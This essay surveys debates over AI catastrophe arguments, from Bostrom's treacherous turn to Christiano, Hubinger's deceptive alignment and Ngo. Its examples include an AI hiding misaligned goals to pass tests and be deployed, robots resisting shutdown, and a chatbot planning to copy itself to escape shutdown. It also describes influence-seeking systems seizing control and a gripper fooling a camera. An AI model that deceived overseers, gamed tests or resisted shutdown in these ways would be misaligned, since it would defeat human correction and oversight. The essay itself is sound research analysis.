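Bostrom's list of pressures includes careers, economic and military interests, and decades of past effort, and his imagined researchers treat the outcome as "preordained". But even without these pressures, a careful project would probably still release a system with perfect test results. If the AI had threatened its testers in the sandbox, it is not obvious that anyone would release it, even under the same pressures. Bostrom gives no reason to think that careers and past spending would outweigh evidence like that.

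The pressures do more to explain why the rest of society fails to step in. In his chapter on decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalise any project they think is close to a takeoff. If political leaders took the danger seriously enough, they might ban civilian work in sensitive areas. But he also lists reasons they might not act in time. Industry groups might lobby against anything that cast doubt on a profitable business, academics might marginalise colleagues who raised concerns, and officials might consider the subject disreputable. As a precedent, he recalls that a few physicists had to work hard to get President Roosevelt to look into the atomic bomb, and that Roosevelt still doubted it after the project had reached full size.

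An opponent can dispute these reasons, and they explain only a failure to notice the danger or act on it, not why a government that took over a project would release the AI. To explain the release, Bostrom again has to rely on the test results, which would mislead officials as easily as they misled the researchers.

### What good behaviour is worth as evidence

If a dangerous AI behaves as well as a safe one, it is hard to see what could ever show that an AI is safe. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, develops this worry by comparing it with a debate in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that God does not exist because some suffering seems to serve no purpose, such as that of a deer burned in a forest fire that nobody sees. They reason that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would permit suffering only if some greater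 good required it. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little about what is good, and about how goods and evils depend on each other, to conclude that suffering is pointless just because it seems pointless.

Danaher, a lecturer in law in Galway, thinks that Bostrom argues in the same way. The obvious reply to Bostrom is to test an AI repeatedly in a realistic simulation and release it only if it always behaves well. That means inferring what the AI is like from what it seems to be like, and Bostrom uses the treacherous turn to reject this inference, on the grounds that the AI could be much cleverer than its observers. Danaher accepts that some amount of evidence might satisfy Bostrom, but he sees little sign in the book that it would, because Bostrom raises the treacherous turn as an objection to several different safety measures.

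Critics of sceptical theism say that blocking the inference leads to moral paralysis, because someone who finds a child bleeding in the woods would have to wonder whether the child's suffering serves some greater good. Danaher argues that the treacherous turn similarly calls for suspicion of every AI system. An AI clever enough to pretend to be stupid might already exist. For all anyone could tell, Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson, the program that won a television quiz show, might be hiding its abilities until it is ready to act.

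Danaher draws two opposite arguments from this. One is that people should revise or abandon a principle with such absurd consequences, and that engineers should keep relying on the cautious testing that has served them well. The other is that if Bostrom is right, he is not worried enough, and people should stop all AI research at once. Danaher does not choose between them. He thinks the choice depends on how seriously people should take scenarios whose only support is that a superintelligence could bring them about.

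The best reply starts from a difference that Danaher himself notes. If God made everything, everything people observe is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas an AI in a sandbox shows its makers only a small, artificial sample of its behaviour and may have a reason to choose what they see. People often discount such evidence without becoming sceptics. A restaurant inspector who announces a visit can still trust a thermometer, but learns less from a clean kitchen than one who arrives unexpectedly.

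Probability makes the point more exact. A test result is informative to the extent that a safe system and a dangerous one would produce it at different rates. Suppose that researchers start with a 20% suspicion that their AI has dangerous goals, and that a safe AI would pass every test. The tests are independent, and the AI passes them all:

| Chance that a dangerous AI passes each test | Suspicion after 10 passes | Suspicion after 500 passes |
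|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | practically zero |
| 99% | 18% | 0.16% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Testing is therefore worthless only against a deceptive AI that never slips. If the AI slips once in a hundred tests, testing works well as long as researchers run enough tests and recognise the slips. There is no need to suspect Watson, because nobody has grounds for thinking it could plan such a deception, let alone maintain it. Suspicion should increase with an AI's ability to understand its situation and plan ahead.

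This reply limits Danaher's objection but does not refute it. Whenever someone proposes a new source of evidence, such as inspecting the AI's internal workings, a defender of the treacherous turn can suppose that the AI is clever enough to falsify that too. At some point the argument no longer applies to any AI that people are likely to build. The defender has to explain how an AI would become that good at deception before anyone caught it deceiving them.

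### Why the treacherous turn needs a sudden jump

If AI capabilities rise gradually, some systems should see an advantage in deceiving people before they are good enough to get away with it. Researchers would catch them, and would then know not to trust clean test results from their successors. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, reports a related objection that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made in 2016. He argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, since a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. Some people call his alternative to the treacherous turn a "sordid stumble". Ben Garfinkel later argued the objection based on gradual progress, and Tom Adamczewski read much of the case in *Superintelligence* as depending on a sudden jump in capabilities.

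Bostrom saw part of the problem. In a note that Danaher quotes, he writes that an AI's makers might catch it when it first conceives of deceiving them, but that the AI might quickly hide that it had had the idea. This is a reasonable answer for a single AI that is clumsy at deception only for an afternoon. It is much less convincing for dozens of systems that different companies build over ten years, because every one of them would have to get through that clumsy stage unnoticed.

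Gradual progress also makes it harder for an AI to choose a moment to strike. Bostrom himself thinks that in a slow takeoff several projects would very probably advance side by side, possibly with none far enough ahead to dominate the others. An AI that struck without such a lead would probably lose, and its attempt would be a warning shot, an early failure that people survive and can learn from. If it waited, it would risk being exposed or replaced by a newer model.

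A jump in capability removes both difficulties. The AI quickly goes from being too weak to deceive anyone to being too strong to stop, and no rival can keep up with it.

Even so, a treacherous turn could happen without a sudden jump in capability. A weak system may realise that its makers would catch it and decide not to try, which leaves them nothing to catch. The AI that wants to please its sponsor has nothing to hide until late in its development. And researchers who catch a system in a clumsy lie might train it until the lies stop, without knowing whether they had removed the wish to deceive or only the clumsiness. But anyone who expects a treacherous turn under gradual progress has to explain why so many earlier systems gave no useful warning.

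In Bostrom's story, people draw the wrong lesson from early accidents. The truck and the drone went wrong through poor judgement, so people respond by making AI smarter. Later in the book, Bostrom mentions, without endorsing it, the argument that people should welcome smaller catastrophes because these work like an inoculation and prompt them to prepare for worse ones. He was therefore familiar with the idea of a warning shot, but he did not ask in the treacherous-turn passage whether failed deceptions might provide one.

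### Racing, six chapters later

Bostrom returns to the makers' motives in chapter 14, on strategy. He defines a race dynamic as a situation in which one project fears being overtaken by another, even if no other project exists. The Allies built the atomic bomb faster because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to one. He expects at least a mild race to build superintelligence, and possibly a severe one.

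He then summarises the race model he had published with Armstrong and Shulman, and uses the term "risk ratchet" for rivals repeatedly matching each other's cuts in precautions. In *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, the policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that the trade-off between safety and capability is as simple as the model assumes. Companies might invest in safety because customers reward it, or because an AI that works closely with people has to be safe to be useful.

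The strategy chapter also contains two other reasons why people might knowingly accept the risk. Bostrom calls the danger from a superintelligence project a "global risk externality" because it falls on everyone, including those who never agreed to it. But he uses the point to argue that everyone should share in the benefits, not to explain why the makers would go ahead.

Bostrom also observes that nearly everyone now alive will die within a century if nothing changes, whereas a superintelligence that turned out well could extend their lives indefinitely. People who care mainly about those now living, including themselves, therefore have a reason to hurry even without a rival. Bostrom presents this as a consideration in deciding which technologies to speed up, but it could also explain why a well-informed person would release an AI that might be dangerous.

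The earlier chapter, on doom, uses none of this, probably because the two chapters have different purposes. In it, Bostrom argues that catastrophe could happen even to people who test their AI carefully, which is a more striking claim than that it could happen to reckless people. In the later chapter he considers what would make the outcome better or worse, including competition, which governments and companies might be able to change. He also calls the treacherous turn only "one example" of the hazards on the way, so he did not present it as a full explanation.

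Racing and deception would also play different roles in a combined argument. Racing makes a misaligned AI more likely, because it reduces the effort that goes into giving the AI the right goals. Deception then hides the misalignment from the makers' tests. A race affects the decision to release the AI only if there are warning signs to ignore. If the deception is perfect, the makers see nothing wrong and would release the AI with or without a race. Bostrom left racing out of the chapter on doom, so his argument there has no account of what people would do if the AI's deception were imperfect.

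### An implied step

*Superintelligence* implies the deployment step, by the test described earlier. Bostrom's scenario makes sense only if the researchers let their AI out, and his remark about what might seem incredible shows that he knew readers would wonder why they would. But the step is not among the three points in his summary. In response to the doubt, he describes how a release could happen but doesn't claim that one is likely, so readers have no stated premise to which they could assign a probability.

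That answer relies mostly on deception, which works only on makers who take good behaviour in the sandbox as evidence of safety. Makers who have understood Bostrom's argument know that it may not be, so their suspicion stays at 20% however many tests the AI passes, and the prudent ones keep it in the sandbox. Bostrom anticipates this objection, saying that one should not be too confident that every serious project would take the point, and he offers his story as the reason. The story therefore has to explain why people who had heard the warning would disregard it, and it does so by pointing to the careers, the money and the decades of effort. Bostrom makes this plausible in a few sentences of satire, but he does not argue for it.

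## 2014 to 2020: critics ask why anyone would release a dangerous AI

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker asked why people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. An extract from the book in Popular Science, *We're told to fear robots*, opens with pessimists who answer evidence of human progress with the story of a man who fell off a roof and said "So far so good" as he passed each floor. Pinker gave the record of past technology more weight than these pessimists did. Ben Garfinkel, another critic of the catastrophe argument, summarised the reasoning in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Engineers have strong incentives to build bridges that stay up, and with most technologies people deal with the safety problems before they cause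 a catastrophe.

Pinker's question about an untested AI does not quite fit the story in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where researchers test their AI and it passes in order to be let out. A harder question for Bostrom is why anyone would release a dangerous AI, tested or not. But this question is ambiguous, because people might release such an AI by mistake or knowingly accept the risk.

An author who predicts catastrophe may therefore need to explain both how people looking for a dangerous flaw in an AI could miss it and why people who found it would release the AI anyway. Bostrom uses the treacherous turn to explain how makers could miss the flaw, but he says little about makers who find it. Critics often asked for both explanations in a single question, and they had different reasons for doubting that anyone could provide them.

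### Drives that somebody would have to build in

Pinker had already argued in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think* (2015) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He thought people who expect a clever machine to depose its masters are generalising from despots and serial killers, whose urges come from natural selection in one species of primate. He could imagine a malevolent person designing and releasing a battalion of robots, but the malice would then come from that person.

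The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed the point in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which help an animal to survive but do not make it want to dominate others. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems have not been through. Even clever animals do not always seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, whereas the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that intelligence in a machine can serve whatever goals people set for it, and that an accidental takeover is unlikely. They worry more about AI weapons and lost jobs, which they would blame on people.

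Bostrom could accept much of this, since it is consistent with his orthogonality thesis and he does not suppose that a machine would inherit a primate's ambitions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell challenged the conclusion in an online discussion with LeCun, which Parlons Futur reproduces. Russell described a robot with no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct, whose only goal is to fetch the coffee. It would still have a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation.

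Russell's coffee robot is a good answer to the claim that somebody would have to build in a survival drive, but it doesn't show that anybody would sell such a robot. Customers would return one that resisted being switched off. To get from the robot to a catastrophe, Russell would have to add that its makers would overlook the problem or have a reason to accept it. His example gives some support to the idea that they would overlook it, because people who have only asked for coffee may not think to check for a survival drive.

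The dispute continues. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has cited an experiment in which researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then showed it an email saying that the company had given up this aim and was shutting the chatbot down. Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." The article questions this conclusion, partly because the email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. Since the researchers supplied both an overriding goal and a means of escape, the experiment is poor evidence of a survival instinct. But Russell's argument requires only a goal that a shutdown would frustrate, rather than an instinct, and the researchers had given the chatbot such a goal.

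### Bounded services and gradual repair

Eric Drexler, whose proposals for restricting superhuman machines Vinge had criticised in 1993, doubted that people would need one all-purpose machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected them to rely on many AI services, each with a bounded task. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues how he understood Drexler's reasons. Researchers had found it easier to build a separate system for each Atari game than one system that played them all well. Specialisation also helps large organisms and economies, which divide tasks among cells and workers. Developers who care about safety have a further reason to prefer narrow systems, because the frightening scenarios usually involve very general ones.

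If Drexler is right, people give up little by refusing a dangerous general AI, because safer tools can do the same work. Vinge had expected competition to favour the dangerous machine because the safe one would be less capable, so the two disagree about how much capability people would lose by choosing safety. Part of Drexler's evidence is weaker now that companies sell single models that write prose and software and answer questions on most subjects.

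Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, relied less on what people would build than on how they would respond to problems. He expected researchers to notice problems and actually solve them if AI improved gradually. A sceptic objected that people in machine learning tend to try random fixes until something seems to work. The sceptic's example was a type of image generator that became popular after 2014 because its pictures were so convincing. Researchers took a while to realise that these generators left out entire classes of image. Shah replied that many users only wanted good pictures and may not have minded. He wanted to see a case in which a random fix had done real damage.

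Shah also asked the sceptic to imagine compelling evidence that any AI system above a certain size would kill everyone, and doubted that people would ignore or hide it. He thought the response to a flaw depends on how strong the evidence is and how bad the consequences would be for society and for whoever decides on deployment. These two factors roughly correspond to the probability *p* and the loss *L* in the earlier toy calculation.

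Shah pointed out that people continue to deploy biased AI systems, although nobody thinks the problem of bias is solved, because the harm is smaller than the benefit of using them. This example is less reassuring than he intended, because it shows that finding a flaw is not enough to prevent deployment.

Another objection was that even one or two developers who failed to understand the danger could cause a disaster. Shah found this more persuasive if AI improved in a sudden jump than if it improved gradually, as he expected. With gradual improvement, a careless developer's system would have to contend with many others of similar strength.

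### The house-cleaning robot

Garfinkel was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, and *Superintelligence* had first drawn him into the subject. He told Lempel and colleagues that objections like Pinker's had not persuaded him at first, because they gave a reason to start out sceptical without showing where the argument went wrong. He later gave them more weight, reasoning that people can sense that an argument is faulty long before they can say why, especially if it uses vague concepts. Zeno's ancient proof that motion is impossible is obviously wrong, but Garfinkel said nobody could explain the mistake clearly until about 1900.

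In the interview, Garfinkel said he thought some classic presentations mistakenly treated intelligence and goals as separate engineering projects. In those presentations, AI systems become more capable whatever happens in safety research, and safety researchers must learn how to give them good goals before a deadline they don't control. Garfinkel described goals and capabilities as entangled, because engineers usually give a machine both through the same work. In a thermostat, for example, a metal strip expands with heat and cuts off the current, which makes the thermostat act as if it wanted a steady temperature and also enables it to maintain one.

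His main illustration is a house-cleaning robot. Suppose engineers train it in a simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a system gradually learns to do whatever earns it rewards. If they write a simple rule that rewards the robot for removing dust, it learns to throw out dusty valuables and rip open sofa cushions to reach the dust inside. The engineers can add a rule about what to throw away, but they will struggle to put into code everything a householder means by rubbish.

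At this point the engineers have an alignment problem and a robot that nobody wants. To make a usable one, they need better methods, such as having people rate its behaviour or having it watch a human cleaner and infer what the cleaner cares about. Safety researchers were already developing such methods. The engineers therefore cannot build a highly capable house-cleaner first and choose its goals later, because they need better alignment to have a product at all.

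Lempel asked whether this worked only because the robot had such a narrow job. Garfinkel didn't think so. The engineers could also have the robot do the shopping, manage its owner's calendar and even help plan military invasions, and he saw no reason why adding each task would make its goals and capabilities diverge.

Garfinkel's example meets both demands because the owner can see the damage and would never put up with it. That also makes it an unusually easy case. Entanglement gives a company a commercial reason to remove flaws that its customers notice and dislike, but much less reason to remove a flaw that mostly hurts other people. The owner of a trading program that made money by manipulating prices might consider it an excellent product.

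### Small failures first

Garfinkel also thought that the classic arguments assumed what Yudkowsky had called a "brain in a box". In this scenario, AI systems do only narrow jobs and change the world very little until, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a single system about as capable as a human. Garfinkel put the probability of such a jump below 10%, though he called the number somewhat made up. He expected AI systems to take over more tasks each year, and to work for longer and more independently. He saw at least a one-in-three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster, but less than a 5% chance that this shift, if it happened, would take two years or less.

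Gradual progress makes it harder for a serious flaw to stay hidden. Before any AI could do catastrophic damage, people would have used many weaker ones throughout the economy, and some of these would have failed in similar but smaller ways. Engineers could test remedies on the weaker systems and use some AI systems to examine others. Garfinkel acknowledged that advance notice does not guarantee a good response, and gave climate change as an example. But he thought people were much better off seeing that change coming than if they had woken up one day to a different climate.

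Garfinkel argued that failed deceptions should come early too. He recalled a robotic gripper that learned, in simulation, to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only looked as if it was handling the object. Lempel suggested that an AI might not lie until it was confident of getting away with it. Garfinkel doubted this, since children lie a lot even though adults often catch them, and they probably need the practice. Even if AI systems got away with nine lies in ten, people would catch some of the lies once enough systems were in use.

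The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If each deceptive system has an independent 10% chance of exposure, the probability that none is exposed is 35% for ten systems and about 0.5% for fifty. But the chances are not independent if the systems are copies of one model, or if similar training has taught them to hide in similar ways. Fifty copies that are all clever enough to wait would give no more warning than one. The gripper is also a weak precedent, since nothing suggests that it understood it was fooling anyone.

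Garfinkel's argument about gradual progress mainly concerns whether people would notice a flaw. He gives strong reasons to expect warnings if progress is gradual, but much less reason to expect that people would heed them. He said only that they would "presumably or hopefully" not plough ahead with systems that kept failing in confusing ways.

### Why such a system would exist at all

The treacherous turn explains why tests might fail to expose an AI that wants to destroy the world. Garfinkel pointed out to Lempel and colleagues that it does not explain why anyone would have built an AI with that goal and the power to achieve it.

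In the earlier calculation about testing, the researchers' suspicion started at 20% and stayed there because the deception was perfect. If it had started at 0.1%, it would have stayed at 0.1%. The possibility of perfect deception is no reason for suspicion to be high, so Bostrom needs a separate argument that it should be.

The usual argument was that most goals would give an AI a reason to seek power. Garfinkel objected that counting possible designs is a poor way to predict what engineers will build. Each window of an aeroplane could be open or closed, and only one combination has them all closed, but nobody expects airlines to fly with the windows open. He thought it mattered more whether the process that produces a technology tends towards harmless designs. He expected AI development to do so, because engineers would see bad behaviour early and because an AI's capabilities and goals are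 entangled, which would stop engineers from making it highly capable while its goals were badly wrong.

The aeroplane comparison makes AI developers' task look easier than it is. Aeroplane engineers know what a closed window is and can check for one, whereas people who train an AI mostly see its behaviour and have to infer its goals. If two goals produce the same behaviour in training, selecting for good behaviour will not separate them. Garfinkel discussed a recent argument of this kind, based on how natural selection gave humans goals other than having as many descendants as possible. He thought its proponents had not yet set it out fully or clearly.

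### The unhappy valley

Garfinkel described how a disaster could still happen despite entanglement, using the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's example of an AI that plans cities. Nobody can write a simple rule for rewarding a good plan, and a hundred examples of well-planned cities would not be enough for the AI to learn from. As with the cleaning robot, engineers would need better alignment methods before the AI was worth using.

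But a bad city plan is much harder to recognise than a torn cushion. The engineers might improve their methods until the AI seemed to do roughly what a human planner does. A city might then adopt it while its goals were still wrong in subtle but important ways. Garfinkel called this stage an "unhappy valley", in which an AI is aligned well enough to look usable but not well enough to be safe.

Entanglement can make matters worse in the valley. The dust-removing robot does little harm because it is obviously unfit for use. Partial progress on alignment turns such a system into one that people will trust with important work. A company could truthfully report that its alignment methods had improved every year, and that customers were happy with the result, just before deploying something dangerous.

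Garfinkel added that even a cleaning robot with the right goals might set the house on fire by accident, and that an AI's goals might diverge from the intended ones outside its training environment.

Garfinkel also considered people who would see the problem and carry on. He said no sane person would keep running the dust-removing simulation once it was clear what it was producing, but somebody might want a system that pursued one very narrow objective, or might want to cause destruction. He thought this could mean that safety research still had a deadline, which would be the day when such a person could build the system, whether or not anybody else would want to use it.

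These concessions outline the deployment step that later authors defended. In the unhappy valley, people deploy a misaligned AI by mistake, whereas those who press on know the danger and accept it. Carlsmith later drew on Garfinkel's points and discussed both possibilities at length. Garfinkel imagined only someone destructive or someone with a peculiar aim pressing on. He left out the most ordinary case, a company that expects a profit and would bear little of the damage. Shah's example of biased AI systems shows that people already deploy products they know are flawed, though the stakes there are far lower.

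### How far Garfinkel changed his mind

Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that his credence in an existential safety failure had fallen roughly tenfold, but he did not give the figure he started from. His description would fit a fall from 50% to 5% or one from 1% to 0.1%, which would leave very different levels of risk.

He compared himself to someone who reads a published proof and finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. The theorem may still be true, and somebody may be able to repair the proof, but the published version does not establish it. His remaining concern about safety came from a much more general argument that AI systems already have safety problems, that future systems may be extremely powerful, and that the damage from such problems may grow with the systems' power.

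Garfinkel was more sympathetic to some newer arguments that didn't depend on a sudden jump, but he thought they weren't developed in enough detail, since many consisted of a couple of blog posts from the past year. If the whole case had depended on those posts, he would not have felt comfortable asking donors for millions of dollars or encouraging large numbers of people to change careers. He still wanted the field to grow, and noted that more money had been spent making and marketing the animated film *The Boss Baby* than had ever been spent on long-term AI safety and governance research.

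### Replies to the interview

In *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* (Elverlin, 2020), Søren Elverlin objected that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised appear neither in *Superintelligence* nor in the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would improve. He thought a spoken interview made it hard to tell which texts Garfinkel had in mind. Lempel referred him to Garfinkel's written notes and slides, and Elverlin conceded that he might have been wrong to dismiss them early on.

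The "brain in a box" scenario shows why the two sides could disagree about what the classic texts contain. Garfinkel said that, as far as he remembered, *Superintelligence* doesn't argue directly for that scenario over smooth progress. He regarded it as a background assumption. A critic who attributes an unstated assumption to an author has to show that the argument depends on it. Garfinkel can do this fairly well for the treacherous turn, which is much harder to defend without a jump in capability. He would find it harder to show that all of Bostrom's reasoning depends on a world that AI has barely changed, because Bostrom's story includes years of accidents with self-driving vehicles and military drones.

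Elverlin also thought Lempel should have pressed Garfinkel further on what would happen if narrow AI systems became very good at programming AI. Garfinkel had replied that applied science involves many different tasks, and that machines would take these over a few at a time. To produce better computer chips, for example, people also have to build factories and obtain materials. This is reasonable for science in general, but improving AI software may involve fewer tasks. If AI systems sped up that work first, people would have less time to learn from small failures, and that learning is the main safeguard in the gradual scenario Garfinkel described.

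In the online forum post *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel explained that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. Wei Dai, who had written about AI risk for years, objected to the suggestion that nobody had noticed the problems before. He had discussed several of them himself. Garfinkel agreed that others had seen them, and said that Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace had written good early critiques.

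The participants disagreed about how opinion had changed. Garfinkel believed many people who worried about AI had grown more sceptical of the classic arguments over two or three years, partly because of a 2018 post by Christiano that argued against a fast takeoff. Another participant thought few people had changed their minds, and that newcomers had arrived with different views. Both were relying on memory and personal acquaintance, so the exchange is weak evidence about the community as a whole.

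In a further exchange with Garfinkel, a reader defended the classic theses, arguing that any case for AI risk depends on the orthogonality thesis, on the claim that very different goals lead to power-seeking, and on progress eventually becoming rapid. In the reader's view, early authors had a vague picture that others later filled in, and their only mistake was to treat it as the whole argument. Garfinkel replied that he did not think the theses about goals and power-seeking were false as usually stated. He thought they were far from sufficient to establish a high level of risk, although many authors had written as if they were nearly sufficient.

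He did not extend this defence to the claims about speed. The classic arguments predicted that growth would accelerate suddenly, by an extreme amount and in one place. If that was unlikely, they contained a mistaken premise as well as missing ones. An author could add a missing premise, such as the deployment step, without changing the rest of the argument, but replacing the mistaken one would require explaining how AI could end in catastrophe even if it improved gradually and people had years of warning.

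## 2018 to 2020: new arguments that do not need a sudden jump in capability

If AI improves gradually, its makers decide many times whether to release a system. They release a weak one, watch what happens, build a slightly stronger one and decide again. Suppose a company makes ten such decisions on the way to a system that could cause a catastrophe, and each time it has an even chance of noticing the danger and stopping. If those chances are independent, the company will go through with all ten releases about once in a thousand times, whereas after a sudden jump a single mistake would be enough to release the dangerous system.

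An author who drops the assumption of a sudden jump therefore has to explain why people would keep choosing badly. The cause has to affect every decision in the same way, so that people who go wrong the first time will probably go wrong the tenth time too. Bad luck would have to recur too often to be the explanation. In 2019 and 2020, several researchers proposed causes that would affect every decision this way.

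### Choosing by what people can measure

Paul Christiano argued against a fast takeoff in 2018, and the following year he described a slower path to catastrophe, in two parts, in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). He thought failure would probably look different from the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

The first part does not require any AI system to be malicious. Machine learning is good at raising a number because a computer can try a huge range of strategies and keep those that work. It can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by testing which messages succeed, but it cannot learn in the same way to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, reducing reported crime is different from preventing crime.

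In Christiano's story, people adopt AI systems that do well on such measures, and over time the measures stop reflecting what people care about. Companies earn profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. For a while, people notice these problems and fix the measures. As society becomes more complex, they have to leave the fixes to AI systems too, and they can judge that work only by further measures.

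This affects every decision in the same way. Each buyer compares systems on the available figures and picks the one with the better figures. Nobody has to be reckless, and the product does what the buyer asked for. In terms of the earlier toy calculation, the benefit *B* is large and easy to see, while the loss *L* is spread across society and hardly anybody can measure it.

Christiano also considered why the rest of society would not step in. He expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would be badly directed. Well-informed people would disagree in good faith, because most people would be getting richer for a while and the AI systems' behaviour would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some states might "really put on the brakes", but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

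Christiano's argument depends heavily on that last claim, though he gives it only one sentence. The claim is Vinge's argument from competition, and it works better here than it did for Vinge because these systems enrich their owners for years before anything goes badly wrong. But it fits awkwardly with the rest of Christiano's story. A country with misleading profits and crime figures is not obviously stronger than a cautious neighbour. It pulls ahead only if AI also brings real gains in the things that decide wars and trade. This is plausible, since people can test a weapon more easily than a policy, but Christiano did not argue for it.

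The second part concerns AI systems that seek influence, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps the ones that perform well. A system that wanted influence would perform well in order to be used. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default. He also gave a reason for doubt, which is that training changes a system gradually, so the system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

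Once such systems exist, choosing carefully between them may not help, because if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get it. Early on, these systems provide useful services and sensible policy advice, but a few fail spectacularly. For example, an automated company might run off with the money, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources to avoid being shut down.

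People in this story therefore get warnings, and Christiano expected them to understand the danger in general terms. He thought they still might not act, because the overall risk would be hard to estimate and the remedies might be expensive. They might wait for a clear warning shot. He added that if engineers fixed small failures well, there might be no medium-sized ones to alarm anybody. This weakens Garfinkel's hope that small failures would teach people enough, since competent repairs could make the technology look safer than it is.

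In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together. At that point, influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to behave well. Christiano guessed that the collapse would start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, he explained why people could not undo the change. He compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated their work. By then, AI systems would be doing almost everything in the world. They would not want the change undone, and together they could prevent it.

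The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on the original post, complained that its wording led readers to imagine a catastrophe without robot armies. An article in Vox had described the first part as a story about human irrelevance. Shulman pointed out that the AI systems in both parts end up controlling or creating military force that people cannot overcome. At some stage, governments would therefore have to automate their armed forces, a decision Christiano passed over quickly. He imagined generals finding their orders ignored, but said little about why they would have accepted such dependence on AI.

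### Behaving well in order to be deployed

Christiano left open how training would produce a system that seeks influence. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave a more exact account. Programmers choose an objective, and training adjusts a neural network until it scores well on that objective. The trained network might itself be an optimizer, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer". Such a network searches through possible plans for those that best serve a goal represented inside it. The programmers never write this inner goal, which is whatever goal happened to produce good performance during training.

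"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) gives the example of programmers who reward an agent for reaching the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent might learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and either goal earns full reward. The programmers find out which goal the agent learned only when they put it in a maze with a blue door and some red objects.

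Unlike that agent, a deceptively aligned system hides its goal. This more serious case arises when a system with the wrong goal understands that training will change it if it scores badly. It then has a reason to act as if it shared the programmers' objective until the threat has passed. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. The programmers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes five trips. The first two are training, and the programmers can correct it only after each of those. If the robot goes to B on the first trip, they correct it and it goes to A on the other four, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both training trips, it can go to B on the remaining three.

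The example can be extended to programmers who may decide not to use the robot at all. If the robot puts the chance of deployment after good behaviour at *q*, waiting gives it 3*q* visits to B on average, while going there immediately gives it one. Waiting is therefore better for the robot if *q* is above one third. If it expected 300 visits after deployment instead of three, waiting would be better at any chance above 1 in 300. Rarely deploying systems would therefore not remove their incentive to deceive the programmers if the reward for being deployed was large enough.

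Hubinger and colleagues explicitly say that programmers are a threat to a deceptively aligned system, because they could shut it down or "simply choose not to deploy it". They regard the extreme case as Bostrom's treacherous turn. Bostrom had started his story with an AI that already had a bad goal, and Garfinkel asked why anyone would have built it. Deceptive alignment gives a possible answer, since ordinary training could produce the goal without anybody choosing it, and selecting for good behaviour would then preserve it. The same training method could also produce the same flaw in successive generations of systems, and an argument from gradual progress needs a recurring cause of this kind.

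The account depends on three conditions: the system's goal extends beyond the current round of training, the system understands what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. The last condition suggests that programmers could take the precaution of correcting a system for as long as they use it. The end of training would then no longer give the system an opportunity to pursue its own goal, although it might still find a way to stop the corrections.

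### What the market would choose

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made an overall case for the risk of AI catastrophe in *AGI Safety From First Principles* (2020) because he was dissatisfied with the existing ones. He found early work less relevant to modern machine learning and recent work "scattered and brief". His subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad intellectual abilities like those of humans.

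Ngo acknowledged in his chapter on control that his arguments about what AGIs could do and want did not show that they would end up in charge. He imagined sending one modern person back to the Stone Age. This person would know far more than anyone else there but would probably not take over the world, partly because they could be in only one place at a time and would have little infrastructure to use. An AGI would be in a better position. Training one takes much more computing power than running it, so its makers could easily run many copies, and a misaligned AGI with internet access could buy or hack enough hardware to make thousands more.

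People could impose something like the Stone Age traveller's limits on an AGI by running it on secure hardware and allowing it only actions they had approved, such as answering questions. Ngo thought this would be significantly safer but less likely in a competitive market. Judging by the trends of 2020, he thought it more plausible that almost everyone would have an AGI assistant on their phone. He also expected strong short-term economic incentives to ignore a lack of safety guarantees, because the danger would seem speculative. He pointed out that people had failed to cooperate adequately on global warming, even though it was gradual and well documented.

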